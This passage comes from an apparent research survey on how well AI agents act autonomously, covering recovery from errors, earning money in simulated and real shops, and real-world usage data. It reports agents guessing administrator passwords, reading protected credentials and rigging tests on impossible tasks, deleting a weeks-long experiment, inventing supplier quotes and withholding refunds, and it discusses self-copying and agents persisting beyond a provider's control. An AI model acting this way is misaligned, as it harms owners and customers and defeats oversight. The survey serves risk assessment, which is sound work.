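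The agents read the workplace records in 97% of the open-ended runs, but 80% of those runs ended at the turn or time limit without the agent writing any files. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask a user for one, so an agent that would have asked a sensible question in a real office counted as idle. An agent that spent the whole run reflecting also counted as idle, though Szeider would have counted its reflection as a pattern of activity.

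Kozachek and Srivastava also reworded the prompts for two of the models, and found that this changed how often the models acted more than what kind of work they produced. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another, although all three prompts meant much the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B produced files or tasks in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the scenario. Under every wording, almost everything Llama wrote was generic filler, while the few files Qwen wrote matched the records.

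In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The software activated each agent on a schedule and gave it long-term memory. At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. The default prompt described each one as a personal assistant and included an instruction that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the team removed this instruction and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of the agents' messages sent without anyone recently prompting them then rose steeply.

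The change in wording probably explains much of this increase, as Masumori and colleagues acknowledge. They made other changes during the same period, so they can't separate the causes. One prompt instructed the agents not to have goals of their own, and the other encouraged them to act like living things, so neither was neutral. The agents could also find out about the project, which may have influenced what they wrote about themselves.

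OpenLife also shows why the choice of frame matters. The agents could rewrite files describing who they were and how they should act, which the scaffold gave them each time they woke. An agent was writing its own goals if we count the files as part of it, but if the agent is only the model, the files were just another prompt. A goal in the files could last for weeks in this deployment, but the model's next user would start with different files.

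An agent with no explicit task still has some direction. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a study of open-ended agents, notes that an agent's choice of goals is always constrained by its software or system prompt, however vague. In *GenericAgent* (2026), for example, the agent began to work without a specific instruction when a user had been away for more than 30 minutes. But it selected its tasks using built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, within limits that its developers had set.

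A better test would vary the agent's incentives as well as its instructions. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a few provoked examples can't show whether a system behaves in a certain way only under contrived pressure or across many ordinary situations. To test for the suspected preference in the sales example, testers could assign the agent a job, let it favour the supplier, and gradually increase the sales it loses by doing so. If it kept favouring that supplier under many different wordings of the prompt, even when it lost many sales, the prompt would be a poor explanation for the preference. The testers would still have to guess which goal to look for.

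### Asking models what they would do

Asking a model about its behaviour takes much less effort than watching an agent for weeks. Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model to choose a response. One tells the model that it is babysitting and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that answers to such questions are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do.

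Testers can draw that conclusion from a questionnaire only if they assume that the answers still hold when a scaffold turns the model into an agent, and that the behaviour carries over to the many situations an agent might face. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. Compared with a model answering a questionnaire, an agent receives different information, has far more possible actions, interacts with its surroundings over time and processes information differently.

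They illustrate this with a model that its developer is about to replace. A questionnaire states that the model will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent in that position would instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody would ask it about copying itself. To copy itself, it would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement, notice the opportunity and carry out the copying, none of which is needed to answer "no" to the questionnaire.

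Questionnaires also depend on models predicting their own behaviour accurately. In one of Szeider's runs, a Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. In a test by Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before continuing.

Questionnaire answers may still sometimes match behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open. A questionnaire can also measure other things, such as whether a model can predict people's moral judgements. To find out whether the answers predict behaviour, testers could ask many models what they would do in certain situations, then place agents built on those models in realistic versions of them.

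## Can agents notice failure and recover without help?

An agent working without a supervisor has to catch its own mistakes, so recovery is part of completing a task unaided. Kinniment and colleagues' definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) accordingly requires a system both to recognise that a strategy has failed and to adopt another.

Recovery involves at least three abilities. Suppose an agent prepares a company's payroll overnight.

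- Repairing a technical error: a download times out, and the agent tries again.
- Noticing that the work has gone wrong: the agent realises that it has been using last year's tax rates, although no error message appeared.
- Knowing when to stop and ask: two files give different salaries for one employee, and only the manager knows which is right.

An agent that retries every failed download may still pay everyone the wrong amount.

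### How repair changes the odds

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of failure on long tasks. It gives an agent the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a human would need. The chance of success is then:

**P(success) = exp(−λt)**

Here λ is the number of fatal errors per hour and t is the length of the task in hours. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, and took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

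Ord's model has no separate term for repair, but it is easy to add one. If the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, only the rest can ruin the task:

**P(success) = exp(−λ(1 − r)t)**

The table applies this to an agent that makes one error an hour on a ten-hour task. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| Share of errors repaired (r) | Unrepaired errors expected in ten hours | Chance of success | Half-life |
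|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005% | 42 minutes |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.4 hours |
| 0.9 | 1 | 37% | 6.9 hours |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 69 hours |

The model assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate, that each has the same chance of repair, and that repairs take no time and cause no new errors. It also assumes that one unrepaired error ruins the whole task, which is often too strict, since a report with one wrong date may still be usable.

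Success depends only on λ(1 − r), the rate of unrepaired errors, so success rates alone can't show how well an agent recovers. A careless agent that makes one error an hour and repairs 90% of them has a 37% chance of finishing the ten-hour task. So does a careful agent that makes one error every ten hours and repairs none. If the job had no error messages and the careless agent could no longer find its mistakes, its chance would fall to 0.005%, while the careful agent's would stay at 37%.

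### Is the failure rate constant?

Hamilton (2026) checked Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate by fitting a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), to METR's data, where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and suggested that humans are better at correcting their errors. Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption.

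But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent makes 2 fatal errors an hour on half of its tasks and 0.1 an hour on the other half. It will complete 52% of one-hour tasks and 42% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 52% success at one hour would imply only 27% at two hours. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task.

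*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs can help test for this. If the rate within each task is constant, two successes in two attempts at a one-hour task should be as likely as one success at a two-hour task. If the two successes are more likely, this suggests a rising rate.

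Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model whose rate clearly fell. The rate seemed to rise for all five leading models in the older of two data sets. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even a clear rise could mean either that errors build up during a task or that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

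*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a simple task. Models were given a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

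To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. One possible reason is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is likely.

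With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they did not refer back to those answers while reasoning. In a separate test, GPT-5 could do up to 2,176 additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do up to 432.

Removing a mistake from an agent's history can make recovery harder if the mistake's effects remain, as they do when an agent deletes a file. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid and had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, take over. When a note identified the error and gave the right value, these models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an uninformative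 note of the same length. In another version, the researchers changed the history to show that the agent had entered the right value but left the wrong one in the grid, and the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

Errors also cluster in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents on software engineering, command-line computer use and science. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning may contribute, but later steps also inherit broken files and false beliefs from earlier ones. Either way, the errors are not independent, so the simple formula will overestimate success on some long tasks and underestimate it on others.

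### Repairing technical errors

Agents handle isolated technical faults well. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They injected faults such as tool failures with a probability of 20%, then divided each agent's success rate with faults by its normal success rate. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1. Such faults are the easiest to recover from, because the agent often gets an error message and can try again.

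The same models were much less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never completes it, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Average consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

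Consistency matters for unattended work because nobody will be there to rerun a failed task. But it doesn't measure recovery, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

### Noticing that work has gone wrong

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a harder test. Letta, which builds agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks in a computer terminal and kept the failed attempts. Five other models then took over the files and command history it left behind. On average, they completed 11.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.3% from a clean start. GPT-5 ranked first at recovery, although it completed only 20.2% from a clean start. Claude Sonnet 4, the best from a clean start at 34.8%, came third at recovery.

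Letta concludes that recovery is a separate capability. The changed ranking supports this, but it covers only five models. Part of the overall drop may come from the choice of tasks, since those that GPT-4o mini failed were probably harder than average. The test also scores only the final result, so a low score could mean that a model didn't notice the problem or that it noticed but couldn't fix it.

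*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measured separately whether agents notice errors and whether they fix them. Six computer-use agents resumed their own failed work without a warning that it contained an error. One of them, Kimi-K3, could complete 66.9% of tasks on a related benchmark within three attempts from a clean start, but it recognised at most 18.5% of the errors in its own earlier work. Across the six agents, runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded only slightly more often than those in which it didn't (15.6% against 12.2%). Agents often identified a problem but left it in place or failed to repair all its consequences.

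Whether an agent recovers from a mistake may depend less on how much it notices than on how clearly its environment exposes errors. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing visibly broke, they noticed it in only about one run in seven. Software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test showed them that something needed fixing. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The comparison covers different tasks and mixes of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But it suggests that a recovery score from coding tasks may not predict recovery well in work where nothing checks the result.

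Newer models still recover poorly. *SecondChance* (2026) started agents from points where an error had already occurred. No model, including GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in more than 21% of unaided runs in any of three environments. Even with a repair plan, the highest rate was 34%. Ordinary success scores hid many of these failures. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place.

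Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* seems to give a more hopeful picture. In 1,805 coding runs, successful runs had almost as many errors as failed ones (2.09 per task against 2.71), but agents in the successful runs recovered from 95% of theirs. That figure is high partly because a run with an unrepaired fatal error can't succeed, so it doesn't show that an agent partway through a task has a 95% chance of repairing its next error.

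Better models may not be enough to solve the problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to find without outside feedback. In the formula, λ would fall, but r might fall too.

### Knowing when to ask

Agents cannot solve some problems without help. *LHAW* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions, suggests that an ideal agent would ask a question when the expected value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which include the interruption, the delay and the loss of the user's trust if the agent asks too often. For example, a payroll agent should probably wake the manager about a missing salary but not about a spreadsheet's title.

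Agents are often bad at judging when they need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed necessary information from tasks and let agents ask a human for it. With complete information from the start, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. Left to decide for themselves when to ask, they solved only 4–24%. Training improved one model's judgement, so the weakness may be temporary.

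*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) supplied missing information at different points in a run and found that timing also matters. Clarifying the goal had almost no benefit after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs remained useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, stopping for any clarification led to worse results than never asking. An agent therefore has to recognise what it doesn't know before much of its work depends on a guess.

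METR's time-horizon tests can't measure whether an agent knows when to stop and ask for help, because the agent has nobody to ask. Fault injection doesn't measure this either, since the right response to a timeout is usually to carry on.

### When persistence becomes a hazard

Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs. A good agent searches for the right file if the name is misspelt in its instructions, but stops if the owner has locked the file to keep the agent out. An agent that looks for another way to open the file has changed its strategy after failure in both cases, but its owner would be pleased only in the first.

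*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks they had no legitimate way to complete. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it couldn't proceed. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials, or rigged the tests to run a substitute for a locked file. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1%. Unsafe requests largely disappeared when the agents had a tool for handing the task back. Only 29 of those runs contained one, 24 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

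An agent can also do damage while overcoming an ordinary obstacle. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which contained the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark still counted the task as solved.

How long an agent persists depends partly on its scaffold. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) is designed to compare rule-breaking with and without pressure to continue. In the pressure condition, the instructions tell the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and the scaffold sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early. Adding such prompts to raise an agent's success rate might also make it break rules more often.

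A single success rate can't separate good persistence from bad. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 80 contain obstacles that the agent is allowed to overcome and 20 can be completed only by breaking a rule. One agent completes all 80 legitimate tasks and reports the other 20 as impossible. Another gives up on 20 of the legitimate tasks and breaks a rule to complete each of the other 20. Both score 80%, but an employer would much prefer the first.

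An assessor worried about stolen models also needs to know whether an agent could get past the restrictions it normally obeys. Testers therefore need to report at least three results: how often the agent overcomes obstacles it is allowed to overcome, how often it stops at forbidden ones, and whether it could get past those if told to.

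## Can agents earn money and obtain the resources they need?

An agent that finishes its work and repairs its own mistakes still has bills to pay. To maintain itself, it needs an income that covers its running costs over time, with no human making up the difference or doing unpaid repairs. In symbols:

**R ≥ C + S + F**

R is revenue over some period. C is the cost of computing, including use of the model. S is the cost of services and supplies, such as hosting, stock, advertising and hired labour. F is the cost of failures, such as refunds and spoiled goods. The agent also needs savings to cover months when its costs exceed its revenue, because it can't pay March's bills with money it would earn in April.

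Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. All the numbers here are invented.

| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue (60 orders at $20) | $1,200 |
| Computing | $600 |
| Services | $350 |
| Failures | $150 |
| Surplus | $100 |

This agent narrowly meets the condition, but it wouldn't if its creator also spent four unpaid hours a month unlocking frozen accounts. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $200 and turn the $100 surplus into a $100 loss. If the creator quietly paid for the computing as well, the agent would appear to earn $700 a month. The agent also needs savings, because a single $500 loss would take five months to earn back and would force it to close if it had only $300 in the bank.

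An agent can hire people and still be self-maintaining if it pays them from its own income. Gifts are harder to classify. Money from strangers is arguably income, as it is for a busker, but a creator who tops up the agent's balance whenever it runs low is subsidising it.

### Partial credit

Early tests measured some of the skills an agent would need to maintain itself, but not whether it could earn a living. Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for "self-proliferation", which includes obtaining and managing resources. They divided each task into milestones. When an agent failed at one, the testers completed it and let the agent try the next, so an early failure didn't hide later abilities.

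The testers also measured how much help an agent needed. An expert chose among several actions that the model proposed, and the testers counted the bits of information in those choices. Choosing one of two options supplies one bit, and choosing one of eight supplies three. An agent that needed fewer bits was closer to managing alone.

The models passed many milestones but failed to complete most tasks. Partial scores can make an agent look closer to success than it is. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent milestones has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

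Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about today's agents. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tested the components of replication separately, including obtaining money and computing power. Other testers gave agents a business to run and measured how much money they made.

### Vending machines in simulation

The best-known of these tests is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, a task the researchers chose partly because many scenarios for dangerous AI require the ability to acquire capital. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders by email and sets prices, and it directs a second agent that stands in for a person doing the physical work. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and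 a formula decides how much customers buy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The score was net worth, which counts cash and unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $907. A person who played once, for five hours and with no preparation, finished with $844. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with.

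Even the best models were unreliable. Claude's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. An agent needs cash to pay for its server, but only one of the ten runs by Claude and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash, because the agents had tied up so much of their wealth in inventory.

In its shortest run, Claude treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's memory filled up.

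The net worth formula also leaves out the cost of running the model, which typically processed about 25 million tokens (small pieces of text) per run. Of the items in the condition above, the test therefore covers revenue, services and failures but not computing.

In its harder successor, the agent runs the machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the final cash balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. One summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, adds that the instructions set a price of $100 per million output tokens, which would mean the agent has to pay for its computing.

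Scores have risen but remain far below what seems possible. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Newer models don't always do better. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored below the older Claude Opus 4.7 however much reasoning effort it used.

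Claude Fable 5 also came first in *CEO-Bench* (2026), which gives an agent a simulated start-up with $1 million and 500 days to run it. Its designers chose fixed rules because an AI-simulated supplier in Vending-Bench can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe, according to The Decoder's *only three ai models finished above starting capital*. Only three of the fourteen models finished their best run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. Best runs are a generous measure of self-maintenance, because a real agent that goes bankrupt doesn't get another attempt.

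### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) moved the test into the real world. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

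Claudius lost money. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it made basic business mistakes:

- It turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.
- It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.
- It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused its largest single loss.
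- It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After agreeing to stop, it brought back discounts within days.

Over parts of two days, Claudius also claimed to be a person. It promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected, it sent alarmed emails to the security team. Anthropic never established what caused this or how the agent recovered.

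In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better tools, such as an inventory system that showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and to procedures, such as making it research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either.

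A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. The chief executive agent ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A merchandise agent with a clearly separate job was more successful.

People still did much of the work. They stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase because it had no way to pay. People also kept the agents out of legal trouble. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Without this help, the agents' failures could have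 cost much more, so the profitable weeks don't show that the shop could have maintained itself.

### Harder businesses in 2026

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales. Leading models could run such machines at a profit by the end of 2025, according to technews's Japanese summary of the company's work, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026). In April 2026, Andon Labs gave agents two larger businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and staff wages. The café lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before Andon Labs replaced the model with GPT, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

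The San Francisco shop began with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that its revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens. The shop therefore failed the condition on computing costs alone, before counting rent or wages. Its manager, a Claude-based agent called Luna, also depended on its human staff for more than physical work. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had to be reminded of a staff policy it had written.

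In the latest results, from December 2026, agents in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* invented and ran fifteen real online businesses, and every one lost money, from $18 to $503. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser, and ran them for 77 hours.

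| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, turned away paying customers and asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 lost more but came closer to self-maintenance, because its revenue covered about 41% of its spending, compared with 9% for Gemini and none for GPT. These figures exclude computing costs, so the true losses were larger. The trial also lasted only three days. Many sound businesses spend more than they earn in their first week, so the results don't show how the same agents would do over a year.

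Some agents already pay for their own computing in a limited sense. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes agents on a platform called iLands that spend credits on everything they do and go dormant when the credits run out. One of them emailed Bronsdon to offer an article, and he paid $8 for it. By the agent's own account of its costs, that would keep it running for a few days to a few weeks. Its earlier income had come from gifts and from work on the platform. Bronsdon bought the article partly out of curiosity, and purchases made for that reason may not support many agents for long.

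### Does a self-maintaining agent need its own model?

All these agents depended on a model or platform that somebody else controlled. The 2023 concept of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is more demanding. To install itself on computing power it has obtained, an agent needs a copy of its model's weights, which companies guard closely and can take up around a terabyte.

In 2026, a discussion of "personality self-replicators" challenged this assumption. With open-source agent software such as OpenClaw, the instructions and memories that distinguish one agent from another fit in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the software, and a commercial provider supplies the model for a fee. An agent like this could persist without holding the model's weights, as long as its files stayed online and its bills were paid. That takes less skill than running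 a stolen model, so it might happen sooner.

The provider of a commercial model can close an agent's account. People who take the idea seriously accept that this makes such agents less dangerous than ones with their own weights, and that early cases may be fairly easy to stop. But the provider would first have to notice the agent among millions of ordinary customers, and it would have less control if models that anyone can download became good enough to replace the commercial one.

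| | Rents its model | Runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| What it must obtain | A paid account | The weights and powerful processors |
| Computing cost | Rises and falls with use | Continues while the agent is idle |
| Who can cut it off | Model provider, server host, payment companies | Server host, payment companies |

An agent could satisfy the economic condition whether or not it has its own weights, because rent is a cost like any other. For a risk assessor, however, it matters a great deal who could cut off the agent's access to what it rents. Even an agent with its own weights can lose a rented server. An assessor who calls an agent self-maintaining should therefore list the suppliers it depends on and estimate how easily it could replace each one.

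### Earning money against opposition

Project Vend's second phase is good evidence that agents can find goods, price them sensibly and keep selling them for months. But the people who controlled the shop wanted it to continue. Anthropic supplied the premises and the model, and nobody tried to freeze the shop's money or shut it down. An agent gathering resources against its owner's wishes would have to cope with attempts to do both.

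Even playful opposition could ruin the business. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a similar set-up in their newsroom, the agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reports that these decisions ruined the business financially.

Simulations can also reward conduct that would provoke opposition in a real market. In a version of Vending-Bench where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke eleven price agreements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs, and in one it reasoned that ignoring refund requests had no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Real customers could complain to their card companies, and the agent might lose its payment account.

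An agent that loses money running a shop isn't necessarily harmless. In the December test, the rules banned unsolicited sales messages, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, and Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth. A thief could retrain a stolen model to ignore such limits. The model could then try fraud, which doesn't require a product that anyone wants.

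A more relevant test would run the agent in a closed simulation where testers play the bank, the model provider and the police. The testers could withdraw one resource at a time and record how long the agent's income still covered its costs.

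## Do test results match how agents behave in real use?

In most of the tests described so far, testers chose the task and controlled the environment. Risk assessors also need to know what agents do when customers choose the tasks and mistakes affect strangers. The evidence comes from records of everyday use, where serious trouble is rare, and from a few incidents in 2026 in which agents attacked real people and companies during tests.

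### How long agents work between human turns

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how customers use its agents covered millions of interactions from two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending an email) by agents that customers had built on Claude models. These agents do many kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link their separate actions into whole sessions. The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, whose sessions Anthropic could follow from start to finish.

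Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

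This growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Regular users may have come to trust the agent with bigger projects, and the product improved. The later fall may also have more to do with users than with software, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and new users tend to give the agent less freedom.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic takes the interruptions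 as a sign that experienced users still watch what the agent does, though these users may just give it harder work.

Even within a single product, the choice of how to measure freedom from oversight can reverse the result. As users gain experience, their agents appear to gain autonomy if an assessor counts approvals, but to lose it if the assessor counts interruptions.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions). These counts don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments, something agents did badly in HiL-Bench.

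Of the actions taken by customers' agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest work to 67% on the most complex. All these figures depend on Claude's classification of the records, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The study also left out any group of similar actions that came from too few customers, so it might have missed a rare and dangerous use.

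### Why 42 minutes and five hours don't conflict

Anthropic compared the length of its 99.9th-percentile turn, by then about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours (later revised to 5.3) for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of the period. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that agents in real use manage only a seventh of what they can do in tests.

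| | Anthropic's turn length | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time it counts | The agent's | A skilled human's |
| What it covers | Work between two human contributions | A whole task |
| Who chooses the work | Users | METR |
| Whether the agent must succeed | No | Yes, half the time |
| What the percentage means | 99.9% of turns are shorter | The agent completes 50% of tasks of this length |

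Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to rewrite a program that would take a programmer five hours. METR would count this as a five-hour task and Anthropic as a 30-minute turn. If the agent paused after 10 minutes to ask which database to use, Anthropic would record turns of 10 and 20 minutes. A successor that worked twice as fast would have shorter turns without being less capable, and an agent that spent an hour repeating a failing command would have a long turn.

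Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its records of its own staff partly support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The comparison with METR adds little evidence, because a customer who can't accept half of all five-hour tasks failing has a good reason to check the work much sooner. To measure the overhang, Anthropic could ask randomly chosen users to check less often and see whether their results got worse.

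### The Hugging Face break-in

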